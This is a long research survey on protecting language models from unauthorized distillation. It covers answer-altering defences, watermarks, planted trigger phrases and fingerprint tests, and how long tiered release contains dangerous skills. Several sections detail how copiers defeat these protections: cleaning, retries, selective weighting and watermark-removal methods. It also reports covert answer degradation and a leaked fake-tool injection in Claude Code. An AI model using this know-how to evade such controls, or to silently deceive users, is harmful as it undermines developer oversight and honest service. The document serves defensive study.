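Calculating it directly would take a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary, at every step of every answer. The researchers found a shortcut. The same product also measures how quickly the log-probability of $v$ rises when the stand-in's weights move in the direction $g=\nabla\ell(\phi)$, which is the direction that increases its loss. The developer can therefore calculate $g$ once, make a second copy of the stand-in with weights $\phi+\epsilon g$ for some small $\epsilon$, and compare the two copies:

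$$\Delta(v\mid c)=\frac{\log p_{\phi+\epsilon g}(v\mid c)-\log p_{\phi}(v\mid c)}{\epsilon}$$

The second copy is slightly worse at the task than the first. The harmful tokens are those that the second copy rates higher than the first does, and one pass through each copy scores the whole vocabulary.

The teacher then picks its next token with probability

$$\tilde p(v\mid c)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p_T(v\mid c)+\lambda\,\Delta(v\mid c)\Big)$$

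where $p_T$ stands for the teacher's own probabilities, $\tau$ is the temperature (higher values make the choice more random) and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose that $\tau$ is 1 and the teacher gives one word 50% and a synonym 40%. If $\lambda\Delta$ is 0.5 higher for the synonym, the odds in its favour rise from 0.8 to about 1.3, and it becomes the likelier choice. A word that the teacher considers absurd would need a much larger bonus.

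Savani and colleagues used the 7B model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 as the teacher, a 3B Qwen model as the stand-in and a 3B Llama model as the copier's student. At one setting, the teacher still answered 70% of test questions correctly, while training left the student less accurate than before. Raising the temperature also made the student less accurate than before training, but only once the teacher's own accuracy had fallen to 20%.

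An accuracy of 70% is still well below that of the undefended teacher. Libon and colleagues repeated the experiment on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and put the loss at about 20 percentage points, so the defended teacher makes roughly three times as many mistakes. Its correct answers can also be strange. In one example, the teacher works out how many tennis balls a player missed and then starts to describe an unusually warm winter in Wisconsin. For this reason, *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that tests of such defences should measure how fluent and usable the reasoning is, as well as whether the answer is right.

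### Other ways to alter the text

Antidistillation sampling has to run the stand-in student every time the teacher answers. DOGe, a method from 2025, instead changes the teacher in advance. According to *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), it retrains only the teacher's last layer, which scores each candidate token. The training pushes the teacher's probabilities as far as possible from those of a stand-in student. The teacher then needs no extra model while it answers, but every customer gets the altered version.

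A developer can also let the teacher finish and then rewrite its reasoning. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) count rewriting as successful if training on the rewritten text lowers the student's accuracy by more than some large margin $\delta$, while rewriting lowers the teacher's accuracy by no more than some small margin $\epsilon$. Rewriting can also plant marks that later identify a copy. Allouah and colleagues tested rewriting and found that it could make the reasoning much less readable, which conditions on accuracy alone don't measure.

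Both methods alter text, whereas *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses copiers who can also see the teacher's probabilities, a case that earlier defences had largely not covered. Its method multiplies the teacher's token scores by a learned matrix. The matrix is chosen using conditional mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another when a third is already known. If the third quantity is the correct answer, lowering this measure removes what the probabilities reveal beyond that answer, such as which wrong answer the teacher rated almost as likely. This would matter most to a developer that still shows token probabilities.

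According to Libon and colleagues, the people who proposed these methods nearly always tested them against a copier who sent each prompt once and trained on whatever came back, unchanged. Real copiers have no reason to be so passive. Libon and colleagues compare these methods to tools that alter artists' images to stop image generators from learning their style. Those tools also looked effective until someone tested them against a copier who adapted.

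### What it takes to break a defence

Libon and colleagues argue that nobody can judge whether a defence works without specifying what the copier can do. They describe a copier by the number of distinct prompts $D$, the total number of calls to the teacher $Q$, and the features of the interface, such as whether it shows probabilities or lets the customer write the start of the answer. They set no limit on what the copier does on its own computers, because the developer can't restrict it.

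They also compared students of the defended teacher with students of an undefended one whose temperature had been raised until it was equally inaccurate. A defended teacher makes more mistakes, and those alone might make a student do worse. If both groups do equally well, the defence has achieved nothing beyond making the teacher worse.

The study tested only one defence, antidistillation sampling, using the original models and 5,231 GSM8K problems. It focused on settings where the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy. In the original test, the student lost about 40 points when the teacher lost about 20.

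Simple cleaning undid much of this. The altered answers often contained long runs of a repeated word or symbol, so the researchers deleted the repetitions with a short program. After that, the student did better than an untrained one at every setting they considered. A more careful version also had GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model, mark meaningless tokens for deletion. Because the model could only delete text, it could not add knowledge of its own. With this cleaning, the student lost roughly one point for each point the teacher lost, compared with two before cleaning. Deleting words to which the student assigned low probability made things worse, and discarding wrong answers made little difference.

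Resending a question when the answer was wrong helped the copier more. With twice as many calls as prompts, the copier restored almost all of the student's lost accuracy at the three mildest of the five settings. At the five cents per request assumed earlier, the extra 5,231 calls would cost about $260.

At stronger settings, both copiers and honest users need more calls. If a teacher gets each question right with probability $q$, a user has to ask $1/q$ times on average to get a correct answer, or about 1.4 times when $q$ is 70%. Some questions are much harder than others, which raises the average. Libon and colleagues gave the copier as many calls as an honest user would need for the same questions, and the student recovered nearly everything at the stronger settings as well. So the more a defence damages the answers, the more retries the developer has to allow from everyone.

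Some developers let customers write the first words of an answer, which the model then continues, and this made copying easier still. Starting every answer with "First" raised the student's accuracy by about another five points. A fixed opening makes the text that follows more predictable, and the defence changes the teacher's choice most easily when several tokens are similarly likely. DeepSeek offers this feature, but Anthropic removed it from Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and later models. Cleaning and retrying don't depend on being able to write the start of the answer.

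The copier in these experiments knew which questions to ask again because GSM8K comes with the correct answers, an advantage it may lack elsewhere. A copier collecting exploits could run them to see whether they work, but one collecting chemical procedures would have no quick way to check.

### Learning more from the better answers

Allouah and colleagues gave the copier even less freedom. It could not send new queries or edit any text, and could only decide how much to learn from each answer. Their selective student gives answer $i$ in a batch the weight

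$$w_i=\frac{e^{\eta v_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta v_j}},\qquad v_i=-\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)\cdot\nabla\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the student's weights, $\mathcal L$ is its loss on some held-out examples of the task, and $\eta$ now sets how selective it is. The product is the one that antidistillation sampling uses to find harmful tokens, with the sign reversed. The developer has to estimate it on a stand-in, but the copier can calculate it on the real student and repeat the calculation as training goes on.

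The researchers also proposed a cheaper defence, called a product of experts, which mixes the teacher's probabilities with those of a stand-in student:

$$\tilde p(v\mid c)\;\propto\;p_T(v\mid c)^{1-\gamma}\,p_\phi(v\mid c)^{\gamma}$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the stand-in's share of the mixture. The mixture avoids tokens that the teacher rates much higher than the stand-in does, since those probably reflect skills that a student lacks. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over three runs, for the same models as before.

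| Test | Defence | Teacher | Ordinary student | Selective student | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.0× |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | Product of experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |
| MATH | None | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1.0× |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9× |
| MATH | Product of experts | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3× |

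On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the ordinary student's score by 23 points but the selective student's by only about five, the same as the teacher's. Being selective made no difference when the teacher had no defence, so the gain came from undoing the defence's damage rather than from a better way to train in general. The MATH results support the same conclusion, though they vary more between runs. Libon and colleagues used quite different methods and found the same one-for-one tradeoff between the student's loss and the teacher's.

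The two defences are hard to tell apart once the student is selective, but they differ in speed. Antidistillation sampling made the teacher take almost three times as long on GSM8K and almost four times as long on MATH. An AI judge that checked whether a reader could follow and verify each step also preferred the reasoning from the product of experts. Allouah and colleagues describe their results as a lower limit on what leaks, because a real copier could also clean the text and ask again.

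### The wrong student

A defence that relies on a stand-in can also fail if the copier trains a different model. A token's effect on a network depends on that network's weights, so a token that damages the stand-in may be harmless or even useful to another student. In the original experiment, the damage did carry over from a Qwen model to a Llama model, but both had 3 billion parameters, and a company might train a student a hundred times larger. Allouah and colleagues' defence needed a different strength setting even when a 1.5B model from the same family replaced the 3B stand-in.

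The calculation also describes only one small training step from the stand-in's starting weights, whereas a real student takes thousands of steps and ends up far from where it began. Once the developer has sent the answers, it can't take them back, and the copier can train several students on them and keep the one that did best.

The developer also has to choose which task to protect. Savani and colleagues note that the loss $\ell$ could measure almost any skill. For tiered release, a developer might use a loss that measures skill at writing exploits and apply the defence to ordinary coding answers, so that these answers teach less about exploits in particular. That would be more attractive than protecting mathematics, but the tests described here covered only mathematics, ordinary programming and conversation.

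### Reinforcement learning after spoiled data

After training on altered answers, a copier can continue with reinforcement learning, which made up for rough reasoning traces in the experiments described earlier. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* also reports results for antidistillation sampling. The table gives each student's average accuracy on GSM8K and two harder mathematics tests. The low, mild and high settings reduced the accuracy of the Qwen student's teacher by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. The low and mild settings reduced the accuracy of the Llama student's teacher by the same proportions.

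| Training data | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 0.5B after RL | Llama 3B | Llama 3B after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Unaltered answers | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Low alteration | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Mild alteration | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| High alteration | 13.1 | 34.3 | – | – |

After reinforcement learning, the Qwen students trained on low and mild alterations had caught up with the one trained on unaltered answers. The paper's title rests largely on this result, which is weaker than it looks because the defence had almost no benefit to remove. Reinforcement learning alone brought the Qwen model to 40.3%, and even the unaltered answers added only 0.3 points to that. On Minerva, one of the harder tests, distillation still gave an advantage of about 2.5 points after reinforcement learning, and the altered answers worked as well as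 the unaltered ones.

The Llama results favour the defence. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on unaltered answers scored 3.6 points higher than the one that had skipped distillation, while students trained on altered answers scored lower than it. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that this may only show the effect of a worse teacher. They also think the defence sacrifices too much of the teacher's accuracy, because alterations that reduced it by less than 10% did not noticeably harm the student. Still, a copier in this position would have done better to discard the altered answers, which is what the developer wants, though the copier in this experiment did not try to clean them.

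### Simpler edits

A developer could edit the finished answer instead of using stand-ins. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine such defences using a 14B Qwen teacher and a 7B Qwen student. The student trained on answers to 10,000 prompts: 3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 open-ended ones. The defences were paraphrasing at three strengths, replacing 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones, deleting the reasoning, and cutting answers off after 512 or 1,024 tokens.

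Jiang used two measures. If $S$ is a model's score on a test, then

$$\text{effectiveness of distillation}=\frac{S(\text{student, defended data})}{S(\text{student, undefended data})}$$

$$\text{cost to users}=1-\frac{S(\text{teacher, defended})}{S(\text{teacher, undefended})}$$

A developer wants both numbers to be low. The table shows the student's percentage scores on MATH-500 and HumanEval+ (a programming test), and its score out of ten on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked by another model. The last column shows the loss to users, averaged over the three tests.

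| Defence | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | MT-Bench | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | – |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0 | 92.7 | 8.08 | 3.0% |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 3.4% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 1.7% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 5.2% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 9.8% |
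| Reasoning deleted | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 31.1% |
| 512-token limit | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| 1,024-token limit | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 1.4% |

Deleting the reasoning cut the student's MATH-500 score by more than half, the only large effect among the 27 combinations of defence and test. Each increase in the share of wrong answers lowered the conversation score a little more, but wrong answers had no clear effect on mathematics or programming. Paraphrasing had no consistent effect, and the student scored higher in mathematics with the heaviest paraphrasing than with no defence. Most of these differences are probably noise. A score of 68% on the 500 problems in MATH-500 has a standard error of about two points, and each HumanEval+ problem is worth 0.6 points.

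Jiang concludes that most edits offer little protection even against the simplest copier. The figures support this less firmly than they seem to, because the measure of effectiveness ignores what the student, already a capable model, could do before training. If the student scored 65% untrained and 68% after distillation, a defence that removed the whole benefit would still leave it at 65%. Its effectiveness would be 0.96 (65/68), which Jiang would count as a failure. Most of the defences in the table have values close to 0.96.

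The apparent success is doubtful too. Deleting the reasoning reduced the teacher's MATH-500 score from 78.4% to 12.6%. Jiang attributes this to the loss of the reasoning, but the teacher had finished answering before the reasoning was deleted, so its final answers should have been as correct as before. The deletion probably removed or garbled many of the answers as well. If so, the student trained partly on damaged answers, and the experiment overstates what a developer would gain by withholding reasoning alone.

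The paraphrasing results remain informative because they fit a simple argument. If an edited answer is still correct and still says the same thing, a student can learn the same thing from it. To teach a copy less, an edit has to remove information, add mistakes or exploit a weakness in a particular student. Copiers can work around edits that exploit a weakness by choosing another student or rewriting the text.

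### Altering answers only for suspected copiers

Developers could spare most customers by altering answers only when they suspect copying. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend this in their September advisory. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, reports that the agencies want developers to subtly change their responses, without telling the user, when they are highly confident that a request is malicious. The agencies also write that copiers switch automatically to another route when a developer blocks one. Copiers who keep receiving answers, and don't know the answers have been changed, have less reason to switch.

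But the agencies also report that the Chinese companies run "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures". A copier can easily run a basic check by mixing in 100 questions with known answers. An unaltered teacher with 90% accuracy would get about 90 right, give or take three, so a score of 70 would be a clear sign of alteration. The copier would need several hundred questions to notice a milder alteration that lowered accuracy by five percentage points. It could also send the same prompts through an account that looks like an ordinary customer's and compare the results.

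Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, try to get past such checks by leaving most answers correct. When a query looks malicious, their method adds a set of numbers to the teacher's internal state to change its writing style. It can use a different style for each request so that the copier finds no stable pattern. Ordinary customers get the original text. The method needs no stand-in while the teacher answers, so it adds little delay. But it can protect only against requests that the developer recognises as malicious, and the harmless questions in an elicitation attack are hard to recognise. A copier could also have a cheap model rewrite every answer in one style. Javaheri and colleagues expect defences of this kind to fail because rephrasing text often removes subtle patterns.

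At least one developer has tried deception in a product. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The code showed that Anthropic could silently add descriptions of nonexistent tools to the model's instructions. A student model trained on sessions with these descriptions might learn to call those tools.

Secret alterations are worst for honest customers whom the developer flags by mistake. In the earlier example of a million accounts, a fairly accurate test flagged 90 copiers and about 1,000 honest customers. If the developer bans them all, the honest ones at least know something is wrong and can appeal. If it secretly gives them worse answers, they may rely on those answers for months. They could discover the problem by regularly running tests with known answers, but large batches of automated tests can make a customer look like a copier.

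A developer could require more evidence before altering answers, as the agencies' "high-confidence" condition implies. Fewer honest customers would then receive altered answers, but the developer would also miss copiers who spread a few thousand questions over many accounts.

The potential harm depends on the subject. Programmers can test code, but so can copiers, who would discard the faulty answers. Neither chemists nor copiers can test a chemical procedure without carrying it out, so mistakes in chemistry answers might spoil a copy more reliably. However, a wrong temperature or solvent could injure a chemist whom the developer had flagged by mistake. Refusing to answer would deny the copier the same information without that danger, although the copier would then know to try another account.

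## Can a copy be recognised by traces of its teacher?

A developer that fails to stop copying may still be able to prove it afterwards. A fingerprint is a detectable pattern showing that a student model learned from a particular teacher's answers. A watermark is a fingerprint that the developer plants on purpose. In experiments, the best tests detect most students trained mainly on watermarked text and rarely flag other models. The tests do much worse when watermarked text is a small part of the training data, or when the copier then trains the student on other material, as a company building a commercial model probably would.

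### How a watermark works

A scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023 biases a language model's choices between suitable words, which it often has to make. Before each token, a program combines the last few tokens with a secret key and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a constant $\delta$ to the score of every green token, which multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by $e^{\delta}$, or about 20 when $\delta$ is 3. If "big" and "large" were equally likely and only "large" is green, the model writes "large" about 95% of the time. If only one word fits, the model usually writes it even if it is red. The lists change with the preceding tokens, so a reader doesn't see the same words favoured throughout the text.

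Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. If a text has $T$ tokens, of which $G$ are green, and the green list holds a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is one half and a text of 200 tokens contains 130 green ones. Unmarked text would contain about 100, so $z$ is 30/7.07, or 4.2. The p-value, the probability that unmarked text would score at least this high, is about 1 in 90,000.

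A student inherits the bias because training rewards it for predicting whatever the teacher wrote, including the choice of "large" over "big" after certain words. The inherited bias is usually much fainter than the teacher's, so testing a model for it takes far more text than testing whether the teacher wrote a document. If 52% of a student's tokens are green, 200 tokens give a $z$ of only 0.6, which unmarked text would exceed more than a quarter of the time. With 10,000 tokens, the same 52% gives a $z$ of 4 and a p-value of about 1 in 30,000.

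SynthID-Text, a watermarking scheme from Google DeepMind, uses a secret key instead of random numbers to choose between candidate words. It adds no bonus to a fixed list of words, and no word becomes more common overall. But after the same few words, the key favours the same candidates each time, and a student model can learn this pattern too.

### How much marked text a student needs

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that the inherited bias can be strong enough to prove copying. They call marked text "radioactive" because it contaminates models trained on it. They used a 7B Llama 2 chat model as the teacher to generate 100,000 instruction-answer pairs marked with the green-list scheme, then fine-tuned a student, a 7B Llama 1 model, on mixtures of marked and unmarked pairs. The marks did not noticeably lower the student's scores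 on standard benchmarks.

The table shows the share of the training data that had to be marked for detection, and the p-value at that share. The developer may have the student's weights or only its answers. It may know exactly what text it sent the copier, or it may have to test with similar text.

| Developer's knowledge of the training data | With the student's weights | With its answers only |
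|---|---|---|
| Has the answers it sent | 1% marked, below 10⁻³⁰ | 1% marked, below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Has only similar text | 5% marked, below 10⁻⁵ | 10% marked, about 10⁻⁵ |

The second row is more realistic because a copier that uses a proxy network hides its requests among those of other customers. The test that used only answers needed about 10,000 queries to the student.

The test can also give a false positive if the student repeats phrases from the marked text that the developer uses as a prompt. Before Sander and colleagues excluded such repetitions, models that had never trained on marked text produced average p-values below 10⁻³⁰, which would have looked like overwhelming evidence that they had. *TextSeal* (2026), a newer watermark intended partly for detecting distillation, includes a similar precaution.

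The mark also transfers poorly if its lists depend on many preceding tokens, because each combination of tokens appears too rarely in the training data for the student to learn its list. In one experiment with fully marked data, the p-value rose from about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one preceding token to 10⁻¹⁰ with two and 0.04 with four.

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, try to get around this problem. Their test doesn't count words. It takes a small, clean model and calculates how its weights would have to change to make the suspect's answers more likely. It does the same for the teacher's answers under the real key and under 999 decoy keys that the teacher never used. After removing the changes that unrelated models have in common, it ranks the keys by how closely their changes match the suspect's. If $b$ decoys match at least as well as the real key, the p-value is

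$$p=\frac{1+b}{1000}$$

A model that never saw the marked text has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking the real key first.

Chang and colleagues distilled 1,200 students of 24 kinds at each of three window lengths. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, their test detected 79% of the students at the shortest window and 45% at the longest, while the test by Sander and colleagues detected 29% and 1.3% at the same windows. Chang and colleagues write that their test mostly misses students that failed to learn the task, so a copier could escape detection only by giving up the skill. Their table shows an exception in the students based on Qwen3-8B-Base. At the longest window, these students solved 87% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems, but the test detected only 24% of the students.

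The share of training data that is marked matters more. At the longest window, the new test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the data was marked, and it exceeded 90% detection only when 75% was marked. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier result at 10%, because these students saw far fewer marked examples. Ten percent of their data was 190 of 1,900 worked solutions, compared with 10,000 pairs in the earlier set.

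Further training can also hide the mark. The mark remained detectable after reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on unmarked reasoning reduced detection at the shortest window to 1%, with 1% false alarms allowed. The students' arithmetic also improved by about five points. A test that used the weights and the original training data still detected 82% of the students, but a developer would rarely have that data.

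### Removing the mark on purpose

Copiers who suspect a watermark can try to remove it. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B Llama student on 200,000 watermarked question-answer pairs and tested three ways to remove the watermark. They reworded the training data with an ordinary paraphrasing model, reworded it to target the watermark, or left the data unchanged and corrected the student's word choices as it generated text. The table gives the median p-value for 30,000 tokens of the student's output at the middle of three window lengths, and the student's score out of ten on the conversation test MT-Bench. The student scored 2.64 before training.

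| Removal | Green list: p-value | Green list: MT-Bench | SynthID: p-value | SynthID: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 3.99 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 4.24 |
| Ordinary rewording | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.40 | 0.015 | 3.05 |
| Targeted rewording | 0.74 | 2.94 | 0.45 | 2.84 |
| Correcting the output | 0.012 | 4.02 | 0.044 | 4.12 |

Rewording the data made the student lose much of what it had learned, although a better paraphrasing model would probably do less damage. Correcting the output caused almost no loss. Pan and colleagues conclude that correcting the output, like targeted rewording, removes the mark thoroughly.

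That conclusion is too strong for the third method. Its green-list p-value fell from 0.10 to 0.012 as the sample grew from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens, as it would if a small bias remained. If the bias stayed the same, 300,000 tokens would give a p-value of around 10⁻¹². The correction is also applied as the student generates text and isn't stored in the weights, so a company that published the weights would publish the mark too.

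A copier may also weaken the mark without trying, by learning from several teachers. When the researchers kept the total amount of data constant but drew it from more teachers with different keys, the mark became harder to detect and the student's quality held steady. DeepSeek allegedly drew on many teachers too.

### Marks designed for copies

Ordinary watermarks were meant for identifying documents, and any effect on students is a by-product. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, designed one for students. Their method adapts antidistillation sampling, but uses the stand-in student to find the tokens that would best teach a copy the mark. If the stand-in gives token $v$ probability $q_v$, and $L$ is the total probability of the green list, the token's bonus is proportional to

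$$\Delta_v=q_v\,(\mathbb{1}[v\text{ is green}]-L)$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. If the green list has 60% of the probability, a green token with a probability of 50% gets a bonus of 0.2, while one with a probability of 0.1% gets 0.0004. The ordinary scheme would favour both tokens equally and produce more strange words.

The researchers compared the two schemes on GSM8K, at strengths that left the teacher about equally accurate. The students differed from the stand-in, and the test used only their answers. The new scheme detected 55% of 100 students and the ordinary one 24%, with no false alarms among 100 unmarked students. A sample of 100 can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 2% or 3%, though the researchers also derive a cautious p-value. If $n$ is the number of tokens in the test and $g$ is the green share, it is

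$$p=e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$$

For the earlier student with 52% green tokens out of 10,000, this gives about 1 in 3,000.

At this strength, the teacher answered only 67% of the problems correctly, though Xu and colleagues describe the effect on it as minimal. Allouah and colleagues measured 87% on a somewhat different test for the same model without a defence. A loss of around 20 points is far too much for a paying customer. The developer could mark only its answers to suspicious traffic, but the fingerprint weakens when a copier mixes marked and unmarked answers.

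A planted phrase can take much less work to detect. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* describes how a second model adds a short statement, in the form "trigger = target", to 10% of the teacher's reasoning traces. The developer later gives a suspect model the trigger and checks whether it answers with the target. With 20 queries, this method detected 99% to 100% of students across three kinds, with a false alarm rate of 0% to 2%. With five queries, it detected 98% or more of two kinds but only 55% of the third.

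Those low false-alarm rates matter because an older method that swaps synonyms flagged every student within 20 queries, but also flagged at least 99% of the models that had not been distilled. The teacher's accuracy rose slightly with the planted phrases, from 89% to 91%. However, the model that rewrote the traces was much larger than the teacher and could fix its mistakes, which could have hidden any loss of accuracy from the phrases themselves.

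The phrases remained detectable after paraphrasing and after the researchers deleted the text around every equals sign. Both steps made the students worse at arithmetic. The copier in these tests had one teacher and did not know what the planted phrases were. The paraphrasing tool dated from 2021, so a current model might reword the traces with less damage and remove an irrelevant equation. The researchers planted the phrases in full reasoning traces, which Anthropic and OpenAI no longer show. Those companies would have to put the phrases in summaries or answers, where customers would read them.

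In *Asking Back*, Mehrabi and Hosseinmardi (2026) put the mark in how the model interacts with users rather than in its word choice. They argue that such a mark could survive rewording that removes word-level marks.

### Resemblance without a planted mark

A developer that planted no deliberate trace can still look for resemblances between its model and a suspected copy. A student might share its teacher's characteristic phrases, repeat its unusual mistakes, or give the teacher's name as its own. *TokenPrint* (2026) measures a less obvious resemblance by giving two models the same 250 prompts and comparing the words that each predicts are most likely to come next. For each prompt, the overlap between the two sets of words, $A$ and $B$, is $|A\cap B|/|A\cup B|$, and the paper averages this over all the prompts.

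Unrelated models also overlap, because they share common words and sometimes the same vocabulary. The method therefore measures how much two models overlap on mismatched prompts, where any similarity must come from something other than copying, and checks whether their overlap on matched prompts is higher. But overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which model learned from the other, or whether both learned from a third.

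Public text makes such evidence still harder to interpret. Since 2022, people have posted huge numbers of AI-written answers online, and anyone who trains a model on web pages will include some of them. The model's answers may then resemble ChatGPT's, or even identify the model as ChatGPT, although its developer never queried ChatGPT. Researchers also publish collections of model answers for others to train on, such as OpenR1-Math, which contains reasoning from DeepSeek's R1. A shared mistake could come from any of these sources, or from a human error that appears in both models' training data.

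Some tests that don't need planted marks have firmer statistics but address a different question. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on models remembering recent training examples better than earlier ones. If a suspect's text correlates with the order of examples in a developer's training run, the suspect probably derives from that developer's model. The method provably limits false alarms, but it is designed for derivatives of open-weight models, not for students of a closed one. *Stemma* (2026) tests whether two models are related using only their responses, and assumes that the suspect's provider doesn't try to evade the test.

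Planted marks only partly solve the problem of public text. If the teacher's developer marks all its output with one key, marked answers will also spread across the web. A positive result then shows that a model was trained on marked text, but not that the model's developer queried the teacher. Using a separate key to mark answers sent to suspected copiers would make the result more specific, provided the teacher's developer suspected the right accounts.

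### What developers have disclosed

Some large developers watermark their text, but mainly to show that AI wrote it. Pan and colleagues report that Google built SynthID-Text into its Gemini chatbots. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it was adopting a version of the same method. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives compliance with the EU AI Act as the reason and does not mention distillation. The closest known case of a mark aimed at copiers is an unannounced fake-tool feature in Claude Code's leaked source.

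The watermark now covers both tiers. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists every version of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether customers use them directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The watermark could therefore help identify a student of either tier, but it is sparse in code and factual text, where few words are interchangeable, and most of the alleged campaigns targeted code. It also depends on "a few words that come before". Pan and colleagues tested SynthID with three window lengths for the preceding text and found that students did not detectably inherit it at the longest, even in a million tokens. A newer test by Chang and colleagues was more successful, catching 78% of SynthID students at their longest window with 0.1% false alarms.

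No developer or government appears to have published a fingerprint result to support an accusation against a released model. The accusations described earlier rest mainly on account records and other evidence about queries. A fingerprint could in principle help settle whether Moonshot distilled Fable 5 into Kimi K3, because K3's weights are public and Anthropic could run the most sensitive kind of test on them. But Moonshot launched K3 about four weeks before Anthropic announced that it would add its watermark to future models and later to older ones. Any Fable answers in K3's original training data therefore probably carried no watermark.

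### What a match can prove, and when

A clear match would show that the student trained on the teacher's text, and perhaps on which subject, but not that it had acquired a dangerous skill. When Chang and colleagues used programming and chat prompts to test students of a mathematics teacher, their test performed close to chance. A developer worried about chemistry would need to test for a match with chemistry questions, then measure the student's ability separately.

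Outsiders would also have to trust the test, because the developer holds the key. If the developer publishes the key to prove its case, copiers can use the key to remove the mark from later data. An independent auditor could run the test in private, but would need a strict threshold if it tested many models, since even rare false alarms add up. Rivals could also forge evidence, since Xu and colleagues note that training on marked text may make it possible to imitate another developer's watermark.

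A reliable match could support a lawsuit, sanctions or a ban from cloud services, which might deter a company with customers and a reputation. It would do little to deter someone who trains a student model for a chemical attack, because that person has no reason to publish the model or let anyone query it.

Finding a match also doesn't let a developer recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the best time to test is before the weights are published. Moonshot offered K3 as a service for ten days before publishing its weights, which would have been long enough to send the roughly 10,000 queries that Sander and colleagues used. To use that time, a developer would have needed marked answers in the training data, a test ready to run, and a court or government able to stop the release before the ten days ended.

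## How long does tiered release keep a dangerous skill contained?

Tiered release can be useful even if a restricted skill eventually gets out, because the delay gives defenders time to prepare. The delay ends when people without vetting can use a model that has the skill and no effective safeguards. That model may be a copy, or its developer may have produced the skill independently. If a developer first restricts the skill at time $t_0$, containment lasts for

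$$C=\min(t_{\text{copy}},\,t_{\text{indep}})-t_0$$

Suppose a developer restricts a skill in January, and another company would independently release an open-weight model with the same skill in July. Distillation shortens containment only if it produces a copy before July. A copy that appears in May, for example, cuts containment from six months to four.

So far, open-weight models have reached a given level of hacking skill roughly four to seven months after closed ones. In the clearest case, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview at writing exploits about five months after Anthropic restricted that model. Nobody has shown whether copying made this happen sooner.

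### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding the first closed model that scored as well as a given open-weight model, then counting the months between the two releases. The research group Epoch AI lists its estimates in *Open-weight models*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), named the American models that Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2 resembled, and the table uses their release dates to calculate the gap. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, makes a similar comparison for general ability, using scores from the tester Artificial Analysis.

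| Estimate | Open-weight model | Subject | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average since January | General ability | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |
| yaroslavvb, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 3.4 |

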